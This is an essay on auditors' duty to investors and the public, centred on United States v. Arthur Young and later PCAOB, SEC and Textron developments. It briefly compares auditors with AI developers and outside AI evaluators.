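# The auditor's duty to the public as a model for AI developers and AI evaluators

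## What is an independent audit, and whom is it for?

In an independent audit, an outside accountant (the independent auditor) examines a company's financial statements and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. The company's managers, not the auditor, prepare the statements, which consist of a balance sheet, an income statement, a statement of cash flows and the notes to them.

An audit involves three parties. The company is the client because it hires and pays the auditor. The auditor examines the company and reports on it. Shareholders, lenders and people considering becoming either read the report, and many act on it believing it is true, which lawyers call reliance. These outsiders are non-clients, meaning that the auditor's work affects them but they did not hire the auditor. They need the report most, but the company pays for it. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the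 US Supreme Court called the auditor's role of checking a company on behalf of outsiders a "public watchdog" function.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, regulates auditors of US public companies. Under the first paragraph of *AS 1000* (2024), the PCAOB's standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, auditors have a duty to protect investors that "transcends" their relationship with the client's managers and directors. This duty extends to existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders, other creditors and anyone else who uses the company's financial statements.

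### One audit, from engagement letter to opinion

An invented client, a maker of farm pumps, will serve as an example. Its shares trade on the stock exchange and its financial year ends in December. The work begins with an engagement letter, which the auditor gives each year to the client's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees financial reporting. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012), the letter sets out each side's responsibilities. Managers are responsible for the financial statements, for the internal controls behind them and for giving the auditor all the financial records. The auditor agrees to carry out the audit and give an opinion, but may decline to give one if the work cannot support it. The auditor also warns in the letter that the audit might miss a significant error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, forbids the letter from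 including an indemnity, which is a promise by the client to cover the auditor's losses if the audit goes wrong.

An audit involves two sets of rules, which outsiders often confuse. Accounting standards are the rules managers follow when they prepare financial statements, such as when to count a sale as revenue or whether to record a long lease as debt on the balance sheet. The American ones are called generally accepted accounting principles. Auditing standards are the rules auditors follow when they check those statements, such as what evidence to gather, whom to question, and how to word the report. An auditor can follow every auditing standard and still miss a breach of the accounting standards, and much of the public's disappointment with audits stems from this possibility.

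Next the auditor decides how large an error has to be before it matters. This threshold is called materiality, and the PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) takes its test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway*. A fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would have thought it changed the overall picture significantly. The auditor has to turn this test into a sum of money. If the pump maker earns $100 million before tax, the auditor might choose $5 million for the statements as a whole. For a single account the auditor would use a lower figure, perhaps $3.5 million, because several small errors can add up to a big one. Smaller sums can still matter in sensitive circumstances, such as when a company does business with one of its own directors. The test depends on the judgment of a reasonable investor, who is not the client, so what the client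 would mind is irrelevant.

The auditor's staff then do the checking, mostly on samples. They watch warehouse staff count the pumps, write to customers to confirm what they owe, and look at how managers arrived at estimates such as the future cost of warranty repairs. Auditors did not always make these checks. Ostling (1986), in *Under the spreading chestnut tree, accountants' legal liability*, describes how Philip Musica, a convicted swindler, ran the drug company McKesson & Robbins under a false name. Musica had studied auditors' habits and noticed that they did not look at physical stock unless a client asked them to. When the scheme collapsed in December 1938, the company's books showed assets of $87 million, of which $10 million in stock and $9 million in customers' debts did not exist. The auditor, Price Waterhouse, refunded about $522,000, five years of fees. Within a year, the accountants'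 professional institute had made stock counts and letters to customers a required part of an audit.

The auditor checks the financial statements to obtain reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The PCAOB describes reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and does not define it as a percentage.

Near the end of the audit, the auditor goes back to the audit committee, tells it which errors managers corrected and which they left alone as too small, and reports any disagreements, delays or refusals to provide information. Managers sign a letter confirming what they told the auditor, and the committee sees a draft of the report.

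The published report is short, and its wording is mostly fixed. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor addresses it to the shareholders and the board of directors and states the year the firm began auditing the client. For most public companies, the auditor must also describe any critical audit matters, which are material areas of the accounts that required especially difficult judgement. In describing these, the auditor normally need not reveal facts the client has kept private, unless the description would make no sense without them.

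The auditor's opinion takes one of four forms. The favorable form is an unqualified opinion, commonly called "clean." The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) covers the other three.

| Form | What the auditor states | A typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The statements are fair in all material respects | Sufficient evidence, and no material error left in the statements |
| Qualified | The statements are fair except for a named matter | The company left certain lease debts off its balance sheet |
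| Adverse | The statements are not fair | Departures from accounting standards distort the statements as a whole |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The company never counted its stock and the auditor had no other way to check |

The PCAOB requires a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception", because it considers "subject to" not forceful enough. If the client blocks an important part of the work, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. But an auditor who has found the accounts to be materially wrong may not disclaim, and must give a qualified or adverse opinion and explain why.

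### How audits became compulsory

Ostling, who worked for the accounting firm Arthur Young, writes that early American audits were reports to management and that the profession's founders took their audience to be the clients who paid them. Some accountants were already describing a duty to the public, however. Barr (1959), in *The Independent Accountant and the SEC*, quotes the accountant Charles Reckitt, who wrote in 1900 that a public accountant "acknowledges no master but the public". Reckitt was one of 29 practitioners whom a Philadelphia journal had asked to define the job, and most of the others wrote about experience and the nature of the work. His remark is better evidence of an ideal than of what accountants did in practice.

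Until 1933 no American law required public companies to publish audited statements. When Congress moved to regulate the sale of securities after the crash of 1929, the first draft of the Securities Act did not require an independent audit. Barr recounts that Colonel A. H. Carter, president of the New York accountants' society, asked a Senate committee to add the requirement, which would make his members' services compulsory. The senators considered whether the benefit to the public would justify the cost to industry, and whether government accountants should do the work instead. They finally left it to private accountants paid by the companies they audit, and this choice created the difficulty about auditors' loyalty.

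The Securities Act of 1933 applies to companies when they offer new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and gave it power to demand audited statements from companies whose securities already trade. The SEC has used that power to require every public company to have an independent accountant audit its annual statements, as it noted when it proposed new independence rules in 2000. The final version of those rules, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, says that the law gives auditors both a "valuable economic franchise" and an "important public trust".

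### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is the difference between what outsiders think an audit opinion promises and what the auditor has promised. Many outsiders take a clean opinion to mean that the company is sound and its managers are honest, but the auditor promises neither. In *Public Accounting*, a speech to the profession, SEC commissioner Cox (1986) described customers who saw any business failure as an audit failure, thought the opinion certified "the absence of management misconduct", and were suing in record numbers.

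Business failure is the simpler half of the problem. The Australian Institute of Company Directors gives the example of a technology company in a precarious state. Its board tests the managers' assumptions and concludes that the company can carry on, since it could cut spending or raise capital if things went badly. The auditor examines the evidence and agrees. Eight months later the company is insolvent because it has lost contracts and cannot raise money in unsettled markets. If the accounts were accurate and the evidence supported the judgement at the time, the auditor's clean opinion was correct and remains so after the collapse.

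In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to consider whether there is substantial doubt that the client can stay in business for up to a year past the date of the financial statements. If doubt remains, the auditor must say so in writing, without conditional words such as "if" or "may". But the auditor is not responsible for predicting the future, and a company's failure within the year does not in itself show that the audit was poor. Readers are not supposed to treat the auditor's silence about such doubt as a guarantee, though they understandably do.

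Reasonable assurance covers material misstatements from fraud as well as from error. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* nevertheless lists ways a proper audit can miss fraud. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in forgery. Managers can override controls they set up themselves. Employees can agree on a false explanation, or a customer who is part of the scheme can confirm a debt that does not exist, and the evidence will persuade even an auditor who has done everything right. The international standard on fraud was recently revised, but auditors still seek reasonable assurance and do not carry out a forensic investigation, according to *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe.

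History casts doubt on Cox's view that the gap is mostly a matter of public ignorance. According to Ostling, the main purpose of a British audit in the 1880s was to uncover fraud. After McKesson & Robbins, the SEC concluded that finding gross overstatements was a major purpose of an audit, even though auditors maintained that they were not insurers. More recently, in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, Paul Munter, an accountant on the SEC's staff, called it "deeply concerning" that some auditors begin by stressing the limits of their responsibility, because this could make them less sceptical and less likely to find fraud.

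The argument came up again over the drafting of AS 1000. CAQ (2023), an audit industry body, recorded the objection that the draft dropped wording that had made the auditor's role clear, which might confuse investors. Accounting firms and related groups sent 16 of the 28 comment letters on the draft, and investors sent four. The objection may well be right, but the profession also has an interest in limiting what auditors promise. That promise has grown before, when auditors started counting stock after a scandal.

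### Loyalty, pay and artificial intelligence

The law usually calls a duty of loyalty a fiduciary duty. It requires someone to act for another person's benefit and avoid conflicts of interest, as a trustee must when looking after a child's inheritance. An auditor could hardly owe this duty to the investing public, because investors do not all want the same thing. Flattering accounts of the pump maker, for example, would help someone about to sell its shares at the buyer's expense. But an auditor can give both of them candour and independence, which means freedom from financial, personal and organisational ties that could bias a judgement about the client. A duty like this, which has some features of a fiduciary duty but does not require full loyalty to a particular person, is a quasi-fiduciary duty. The SEC's "public trust" sounds like one, although elsewhere in the same document the SEC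 went further and described an auditor "whose only master is the investing public".

Artificial intelligence involves a similar set of relationships. An AI developer is a company that trains and releases the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of their own models and the safeguards on them. This puts them in roughly the same position as the pump maker, a company describing itself. An AI evaluator is an outside organisation, such as METR, that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. In 2026 some evaluators began to work inside the developers. An evaluator's position is closer to the auditor's. The non-clients are everyone whom a dangerous model might harm, including people who will never read a risk report and so cannot rely on it. Can someone whom one party pays or gives access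 owe a primary duty to others? If auditors do owe such a duty, does anyone in AI owe it too?

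## What did the Supreme Court decide in United States v. Arthur Young?

The U.S. Supreme Court decided that the IRS could read an auditor's private notes on how much more tax its client might owe. No investor was a party to the case, and nobody accused the auditor of a bad audit. The well-known lines about the auditor's allegiance to the public come from the Court's explanation of why it gave the notes no special confidentiality.

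### The notes and the summons

Amerada Hess, an oil company, hired the accounting firm Arthur Young as its independent auditor in November 1971. Like other public companies, Amerada had to keep a reserve for extra tax it might owe. Tax law is ambiguous in many places. For example, a company may report the proceeds of a sale as a capital gain when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would treat them as ordinary income.

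An auditor has to judge whether the reserve is large enough. Arthur Young's staff therefore looked for doubtful items in Amerada's tax returns, asked managers about them and estimated what the company would owe in the worst case. Accountants call the written record of this work the tax accrual workpapers. Chief Justice Burger, who wrote the Court's opinion, observed that they pinpoint the "soft spots" on a return. They can also show how much a client would concede in a settlement, which the IRS would like to know before it negotiates. In the official transcript of the hearing, *United States v. Arthur Young & Company* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1984), Arthur Young's lawyer, Carl Liggio, gives the example of a client that plans to settle a dispute for 60 cents on the dollar.

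In 1976, after news broke that many American companies had made illegal payments abroad, Amerada's directors set up a committee to look for wrongdoing and hired Arthur Young and a law firm to investigate. They found only minor improprieties. In the appeal court's ruling, *United States of America v. Arthur Young & Company*, Chief Judge Feinberg (1982) wrote that this inquiry had apparently prompted the IRS to open a criminal investigation. In Burger's account, the IRS's own routine audit uncovered the problem, $7,830 of questionable payments from a "special disbursement account". In April 1978 the IRS issued a summons for all of Arthur Young's files on Amerada, about a quarter of a million pages. Amerada told the firm not to comply, and the IRS went to court.

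The trial judge ordered Arthur Young to hand over nearly everything. On appeal, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed about the ordinary audit papers but protected the tax accrual workpapers by two votes to one. Feinberg saw a conflict between tax law, which gives the IRS broad power to demand documents, and securities law, which depends on companies being open with their auditors. He resolved it by creating an immunity for these workpapers. The IRS could overcome the immunity in a case of fraud, or by showing a real need for the papers, such as when a fire had destroyed the company's own records.

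### The reversal

In March 1984 the justices unanimously rejected the new immunity. Burger started with the statute, which lets the IRS summon papers that "may be relevant" to a tax inquiry. An auditor's list of weak points in a tax return easily meets that test. Congress had made no exception for auditors, and Burger thought courts should not add one without "unambiguous directions from Congress". The Court had also held in 1973, in *Couch v. United States*, that federal law recognises no accountant-client privilege, which would keep conversations between the two out of a legal inquiry.

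Amerada also argued that seeing the auditor's papers would give the IRS an unfair advantage. Burger answered that the SEC, or a private investor suing under the securities laws, could already obtain the same papers, and he saw no sound reason to give the IRS less. He added that the IRS had tightened its internal rules and would now ask for such papers only in "unusual circumstances". He accepted that full disclosure by companies to their auditors is in the public interest, but said the government's need for tax information also mattered. He left it to Congress to choose between the two.

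### Why an auditor is not like a lawyer

Feinberg had modelled the auditors' immunity on one that lawyers have. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court shielded the notes a lawyer makes while preparing for a lawsuit, a protection known as the work-product doctrine. Lawyers must be able to write down the weaknesses of a client's case without the other side reading them. Feinberg reasoned that auditors who write down the weaknesses of a client's tax return need something similar.

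Burger replied that lawyers and auditors serve different purposes. A lawyer is "the client's confidential adviser and advocate" and must present the client's case in the most favourable light. An independent auditor certifies accounts so that other people can use them. The work-product doctrine also fit the case poorly because nobody had prepared the notes in anticipation of litigation, as Liggio conceded to Justice O'Connor.

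Judge Newman, who dissented from Feinberg's ruling in 1982, had already drawn this contrast in language very close to Burger's. He wrote that auditors of public companies have responsibilities to the public that "far transcend" their private employment. He noted that a lawyer can still defend a client who hides facts, but an auditor has to refuse to certify a company's accounts if the company stops the auditor from finding out the truth.

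At the hearing, the justices wondered whether the difference between lawyers and accountants lay in their profession or in their work. Justice Rehnquist imagined lawyer-accountants who did exactly what auditors do. Mark Levy, who argued for the government, thought they should get no more confidentiality than accountants, since they would have the same obligations under the securities laws. Justice Powell had already raised a harder case, pointing out that lawyers also file formal opinions with the SEC, for instance that a company has validly authorised its new shares. Levy replied that he did not know enough about those duties to answer. Burger's opinion does not address the question, and its description of a lawyer's role fits only lawyers acting as advocates.

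### The watchdog passage

Burger wrote that by certifying a company's public reports, the auditor assumes "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". On this wording, the responsibility comes from the act of certifying, so an accountant who only fills in a company's tax return does not take it on. The word "transcending" also places this responsibility above the auditor's duties to the client, though the auditor must still perform the client's contract.

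Burger then wrote that the auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. The word "ultimate" allows for lesser allegiances that give way in a conflict. He did not explain what an auditor should do when these groups disagree. For example, a bank that has lent to the company may prefer cautious accounts that discourage a large dividend, while a shareholder may want the dividend.

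The list is also odd because it omits the government, which won the case. Levy had told the justices that an auditor's "paramount duty" is to the public, which he said included the government as well as investors and creditors. Burger kept the investors and creditors but left out the government. So the IRS won because a statute allowed it to ask for the papers and an auditor's role gave no good reason to refuse, not because Arthur Young owed it loyalty.

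Burger added that the "public watchdog" function requires "total independence from the client at all times". Arthur Young's ties to Amerada show how hard it is to take this literally. Amerada had chosen the firm, hired it again for the internal investigation, and had one of the firm's partners sign the company's tax returns. The firm refused the summons partly on Amerada's instructions. The justices did not consider whether any of this compromised the firm, and Burger did not discuss who pays for an audit. Regulators deal with such ties through detailed independence rules.

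Burger argued in a footnote that accounts must be accurate and that the public must also perceive them as accurate. He thought that giving auditors the secrecy that lawyers have would encourage investors to see them as the company's advocates. If that happened, he wrote, "the value of the audit function itself might well be lost".

The last phrase, "complete fidelity to the public trust", sounds like the duty of a trustee, who must take the beneficiary's side. But Burger did not call the auditor a fiduciary, and in the next sentence he described "a disinterested analyst charged with public obligations". Because a disinterested analyst takes nobody's side, including the investors', the auditor's duty is closer to a quasi-fiduciary duty of candour and independence than to full loyalty.

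### Is the passage binding law?

The Supreme Court held only that the IRS can use its summons power to obtain an independent auditor's tax accrual workpapers, and that no work-product immunity protects them. Lower courts must follow this holding, while other remarks in the opinion may persuade them but are not binding.

Burger used the watchdog passage to explain why the lawyers' doctrine does not extend to auditors. It was only one of several reasons, and the government would probably have won without it. At the hearing, Levy argued that the IRS could also demand such papers from the auditor of a small private company, which has no investing public to protect. Another federal appeals court had recently allowed such a demand in *In re Newton* (1983), which involved a closely held company.

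The summary at the head of the printed case can mislead readers because it lists the auditor's allegiance to investors under "Held", as though the justices had ruled on it. According to a note in the Westlaw edition of Burger (1984), *U.S. v. Arthur Young & Co*, the Court's Reporter of Decisions wrote the summary for readers' convenience, and it is not part of the opinion. The safest reading is that Burger described the auditor's role to support a ruling about secrecy.

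That reading matters most to investors who have lost money, because the passage gives them no right to sue. Burger mentioned investors' lawsuits only to point out that plaintiffs could obtain the workpapers, and those plaintiffs already have a claim under some other law. Whether people who never hired an auditor have a claim against it depends on statutes and state court decisions that *Arthur Young* did not change.

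The case also did little to make auditors tell the public more. The IRS got the notes, but the creditors and shareholders to whom the auditor supposedly owes ultimate allegiance did not. Levy had looked through Amerada's annual filings and found no separate item for the tax it might owe, let alone a breakdown. The only public warning Burger discussed is the audit opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough information about the tax reserve has to give something less than a clean opinion, which lets investors see that there may be a problem. But the ruling does not require auditors to disclose a client's secrets to the public, so an auditor who is satisfied with the reserve need not publish the questionable tax positions behind it.

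### Would companies stop talking to their auditors?

The best argument for secrecy was that it protected investors, not just the company. Feinberg expected that "a prudent organization might not be perfectly candid" with its auditor if the IRS could read the results. The auditor would then know less, the tax reserve would be less reliable, and investors would suffer. On this view, an auditor serves the public better by keeping some information from the government.

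Newman found the argument unpersuasive because it assumed that companies would deceive their auditors, and so break securities law, to avoid tax they might lawfully owe. He also thought the same reasoning would protect all of a company's tax records, since companies have a motive to keep poor records of anything the IRS might use against them.

Justice Powell asked Liggio whether companies would conceal information from their auditors. Liggio said no, but predicted that they would volunteer less and that getting answers would be "like pulling teeth". He cited a 1981 study by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, which he said showed that relations had already deteriorated. Justice Stevens countered that an auditor can always get the information by refusing to certify the accounts without it. He suspected that the real worry was about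 information auditors did not want in the file.

Burger adopted much the same answer. An auditor may not simply accept a company's word that its reserve is adequate, and cannot give a clean opinion if managers withhold information. Burger reasoned that "responsible corporate management" would not risk losing a clean opinion to hide a questionable position on an old tax return, so companies would keep disclosing information to their auditors even without a promise of secrecy.

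Kline's note in the *Cornell Law Review*, *United States v. Arthur Young & Co* (1986), pointed out that the threat works only if the auditor notices that someone is holding back. Managers will rarely refuse to answer a direct question. They are more likely to stop volunteering information, and an auditor who has never heard of a doubtful tax position cannot know that it is missing. Auditors run their own tax checks, but these cover only parts of the books. Kline also foresaw that auditors might protect clients by writing less down, replacing the detailed list of doubtful items with a general memorandum.

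Materiality, the size below which an error does not matter, widens the gap. Liggio told Stevens that an auditor with incomplete information would qualify the opinion only if the accounts might be materially wrong. If the pump maker's threshold is $5 million, its managers could keep quiet about a deduction that might cost $2 million, and an auditor who sensed their reluctance might still properly give a clean opinion. Burger's answer therefore handles open obstruction well but does little about ordinary reticence.

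Feinberg could still be wrong. Kline admitted that nobody yet knew whether companies would become less frank, and much of the evidence that they would came from accountants and companies that wanted the immunity. Kline's reply to Burger's footnote about appearances is stronger. Twenty states already gave some protection to communications between accountants and clients, and the public there had apparently not concluded that auditors were their clients' advocates. Kline added that auditors who seemed to work for the IRS might lose credibility too, because professional standards required "judicial impartiality" rather than a prosecutor's attitude.

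### What happened after 1984

Kline wanted Congress to protect auditors' tax notes by statute. In 1998 Congress did create a limited privilege for tax practitioners, but it covers tax advice rather than audit work. A client can keep an accountant's confidential tax advice from the IRS if the same advice from a lawyer would have been privileged. The privilege applies only in non-criminal tax matters before the IRS or in federal court cases involving the government. This is an exception to the statement in *Couch* and *Arthur Young* that federal law has no accountant-client privilege. It does little for audits, because a company can lose the protection by sharing the advice with its independent auditor.

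Textron learned this in *United States v. Textron* (2009), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The Department of Justice's *Textron Inc. v. United States*, a brief urging the Supreme Court not to hear the company's appeal, sets out the facts. The IRS discovered that Textron had repeatedly used a type of tax shelter the agency considered abusive, and demanded both the auditor's and Textron's own tax accrual workpapers for 2001. *Arthur Young* had settled only the status of the auditor's workpapers.

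Textron's papers included a spreadsheet of every material item on its tax return that the IRS might challenge. To set a reserve for each item, staff multiplied the amount in dispute by their estimate of the IRS's chance of winning. For example, if $10 million of tax was in doubt and the IRS had a 40 per cent chance, the reserve would be $4 million. The IRS had good reason to want the spreadsheet, since Textron's return ran to more than 4,000 pages.

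The trial judge held that Textron had given up any tax-practitioner privilege by showing its analysis to its auditor, Ernst & Young. But he accepted that the papers were work product, because Textron would not have prepared them without the prospect of a dispute with the IRS. The full First Circuit reversed the work-product ruling in August 2009, with two judges dissenting. Boudin (2009), writing for the majority, found that Textron had made the papers in the ordinary course of business, to satisfy securities law and its auditor, and not for use in litigation. The dissenters thought the papers served both purposes. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

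*Textron* extended the practical reach of *Arthur Young* from the auditor's notes to the client's, though on different grounds. Syfert's *United States v. Arthur Young & Co*, a citation listing, shows that the *Textron* opinions repeat the "ultimate allegiance" sentence word for word, but the result depended on why Textron wrote the papers, not on the auditor's loyalty to investors. Boudin was also more open than Burger about weighing policy. In a line that the legal news site Mondaq reproduces, he wrote that the reach of work-product protection depends on "a balancing of policy concerns", a task Burger had left to Congress.

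The First Circuit also rejected the frankness objection, because companies are legally obliged to prepare these papers whatever the IRS does with them. Later evidence gives the court's view some support. According to the Department of Justice, thousands of public companies share such papers with their auditors every year. The AICPA had asked the Supreme Court for secrecy in 1984, but by 2006 it was advising that the papers were indispensable to an audit even though the IRS "could legally" obtain them. That same year, the board that writes American accounting standards accepted that its rules might give the tax authorities a "roadmap", which Feinberg had wanted to prevent.

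This evidence is weaker than it looks. The department was arguing its own case, and the fact that the papers exist does not show how candidly they were written. The IRS has also seldom used the power it won. Since 2002, its policy has been to seek the papers when it suspects particular kinds of tax avoidance, so most companies have had little reason to withhold information. Nobody knows how they would behave if the IRS asked for the papers every year.

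The watchdog passage has had more influence outside tax disputes. The SEC relied on the case in its 2000 rules on auditor independence, including Burger's point that investors must be able to see that an auditor is independent. The AICPA's code of conduct, adopted in 1988, calls on members to honour the public trust, a phrase close to Burger's. The PCAOB's AS 1000 uses his verb, "transcend", for the auditor's duty to protect investors. The PCAOB can discipline auditors who breach its standards. The 1984 decision attached no penalty to the duty and only required Arthur Young to hand over a file of tax notes.

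## Why would an auditor owe anything to people who do not pay?

In *Arthur Young*, Chief Justice Burger wrote that auditors take on a public responsibility by certifying accounts, but he did not explain why certifying should create one. People who do paid work ordinarily owe it to whoever pays. The pump maker pays its auditor, while someone who later buys shares in the company pays the auditor nothing and has never met anyone from the firm.

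Existing shareholders pay indirectly, since the fee comes out of the profits of a company they own. That might justify a duty to them, but not to a future buyer or a bank considering a loan. There are four arguments for extending the duty to these people too.

| Ground | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Invited reliance | The auditor publishes an opinion so that outsiders will act on it. Anyone who deliberately gets others to depend on their word must make sure it is good. | The auditor owes readers an honest and careful opinion. |
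| Public franchise | The state makes companies buy audits and lets only licensed accountants sell them. Those who accept the benefits of a fair arrangement must do their part in it. | The profession owes the public the service for which the state created the market. |
| Vulnerability | Outsiders cannot inspect the company, but the auditor can. People must protect those whose interests depend specially on what they do. | The auditor must protect outsiders from false accounts. |
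| Voluntary undertaking | An auditor's job includes well-known duties to outsiders. Someone who freely takes a job takes on its known duties. | The auditor owes outsiders those duties. |

Three awkward cases help distinguish the arguments. In the first, an auditor signs an opinion that nobody ever reads. In the second, a stock analyst with no accounting licence knows everything a company's auditor knows. In the third, an accountant preparing a businesswoman's private tax return comes across evidence that her company is inventing sales.

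### Inviting people to rely

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the assurance they give. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes in full, applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect some action, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, and means to provide that assurance. Both must also know all this about each other. The first person must then do as expected, unless the other releases them or there is some special justification. Van Roojen points out in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that the principle can bind someone who never said the word "promise".

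This fits an audit fairly well. A firm that takes on the pump maker as a client knows that lenders and investors want assurance that an outsider has checked the stock, and it publishes a report to give them that assurance. If its staff never visit the warehouse, the firm wrongs those lenders and investors, even if the report did not change what they did. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) discusses Scanlon's example of a man who asks a friend to promise to keep an embarrassing secret. The man would have acted no differently without the promise, but the friend still wrongs him by telling. Likewise, a shareholder who would have kept the shares anyway can still complain about a sham audit.

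Principle F fits auditing imperfectly, because it concerns future conduct and an audit opinion mostly describes work the auditor has already done. Scanlon also has weaker principles, under which someone who has raised a false expectation may give a warning or compensation instead of doing what was expected. Auditing rules similarly let an auditor who cannot complete the work disclaim an opinion. So outsiders seem to have a claim to a truthful report rather than to a completed audit.

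An auditor's duty to investors is harder to justify if they never read the opinion. George O. May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, wrote in a 1933 letter that few people buy securities because of what the prospectus tells them, and called the investor who does "a comparatively rare bird". Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, quotes the letter and notes that May may have been playing down auditors' work to counter people who treated accounts as an exact science. One reply is that investors rely on the opinion indirectly. Sommer (1973), in *The Legal Liability of the Accountant*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner, quotes a professor who argued in 1937 that accountants are also responsible to investors who follow the judgement of intermediaries. This argument covers a shareholder who never reads the report but follows a broker who does, though not one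 whose broker never reads it either.

A related objection, from Encarnacion (2024) in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, is that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. Scanlon himself discusses the troublesome case of a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes a new one. By the same reasoning, an audit firm with a terrible record would owe investors less than a trusted firm, which is absurd. The philosophers Nicholas Southwood and Daniel Friedrich avoid this result by arguing that inviting trust is enough to create the obligation, whether or not anyone responds with trust. Their version also covers an audit opinion that nobody reads, because the auditor invited trust by publishing it.

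On this ground, the unlicensed analyst owes investors nothing before publishing anything. If the analyst publishes a report on the pump maker, the analyst owes readers honesty and reasonable care, as the auditor does. The accountant who prepares the tax return has invited the client, and perhaps the tax authority, to rely on the work, but has not invited the company's investors to do so.

Critics also accuse Scanlon of circular reasoning. People expect you to keep a promise because you are obliged to, yet on his theory you are obliged because they expect it. Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can avoid the circularity without help. The objection hardly matters in auditing, because investors have other reasons to trust an auditor, chiefly the law and the regulators who enforce it. But invited reliance then depends in practice on arrangements made by the state.

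### Colonel Carter and the public franchise

The best evidence for a bargain between the profession and the state is Colonel Arthur H. Carter's 1933 testimony to the Senate Banking and Currency Committee. Carter led the New York accountants' society and was the managing partner of Haskins & Sells, one of the largest accounting firms. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*, he was apparently the only witness from the organised profession. Drafts of the securities bill would have required an audit only when a company's filed statements looked doubtful.

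Carter wanted every company to have an independent audit before it sold securities to the public. He told the senators that there were about 15,000 certified public accountants in the country and that 85 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had audits. Senator Barkley asked how these accountants differed from controllers, the employees who run a company's accounts. Carter answered that a controller takes orders from superiors and "is not independent", and that public accountants audit the controllers. When Barkley asked who audited the accountants, Carter answered, "Our conscience."

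Senator Reynolds asked why the government should not hire five or six hundred of Carter's members and do the work itself. Carter doubted that they would leave private practice and said Washington would need more buildings to house them. He also argued that accountants who had worked for a company for 20 years could examine it more cheaply and quickly than officials could. This argument is hard to reconcile with his point about controllers, since a firm that has depended on a client's fees for 20 years also has a reason to please it. Wiesen found little discussion of auditors' independence in the hearings, even though using federal auditors would have meant that companies no longer had to pay the people checking them.

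The committee gave Carter what he asked for. The American Accounting Association's short biography *Arthur Hazelton Carter* calls the result an "audit franchise". Forty years later, Sommer reminded accountants that society had given them a role that their profession had "in some measure" sought and been paid for.

This history supports a moral argument based on John Rawls's principle of fairness. Rawls held that people must do their part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. An auditor who joined the profession in 1990 made no deal with the Senate but has accepted the benefits, which are large. *Summary of the Accounting Establishment* (1976), a critical study by the staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management, found that the eight biggest firms audited 92 per cent of the companies on the New York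 Stock Exchange and estimated their partners' combined earnings at more than $500 million a year. It also found "little evidence that they serve the public". If the staff were right, the firms broke a duty of fairness by taking the benefits without doing their part.

Carter promised little in return on the profession's behalf. He insisted that an audit report is only an opinion, objected to making anyone swear that accounts were correct, and said that subordinates usually did the detailed work. Wiesen, who went through the record, disagrees with Barr and the SEC, who later described a committee that had considered the matter at length. Carter had filled less than eight pages of transcript when the chairman said he would "like to get through with this". The chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, which was about to administer the new law, admitted that he did not know what auditors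 did.

By the 1970s, SEC officials were citing this episode as proof that Congress expected auditors to act as an arm of government, while others cited it as proof that Congress wanted auditors and managers to work together in confidence. The foreword to Wiesen's study concludes that both sides had made too much of it. The AICPA published the study and had an interest in that conclusion, but the transcript Wiesen quotes supports it. The text of the 1933 Act is better evidence of a bargain than the hearing. William O. Douglas, whom Wiesen counts among its main drafters, wrote that year with a co-author that the Act measured an accountant's duty "by his service to investors" rather than by relations with the employer.

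An auditor's duty to the public depends on why the state created a protected market for audits. Congress required audits because investors needed more than a company's own word, so an auditor who simply repeats that word benefits from the requirement without providing the service investors needed. A franchise alone does not create much of a duty to the public. Many cities license taxi drivers and limit their number, but people don't conclude that drivers owe allegiance to pedestrians.

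This argument easily explains why an auditor owes the public a duty even when nobody reads the opinion, because the company had to buy the audit and the firm earned its fee either way. It implies no such duty for the analyst, who has no protected market, and little for the accountant preparing a tax return, because no law makes the client buy that service.

Van Roojen distinguishes two reasons why breaking a promise might be wrong. If it is wrong because it damages a useful practice, everyone who supports the practice has an equal complaint, but if it is wrong because it betrays an expectation, the person who held that expectation has a special complaint. A careless audit can be wrong for both reasons, so the investor who trusted the opinion has a personal grievance and the public has a general one, which a regulator can take up on its behalf.

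### People who cannot check for themselves

The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks all special duties come from dependence. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that people acquire responsibilities toward others "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to their choices, in the words of *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online summary of the book. According to *Promises and Contracts*, from the same series of summaries, he held that even a promise binds more because other people build their plans around it than because it is an act of will.

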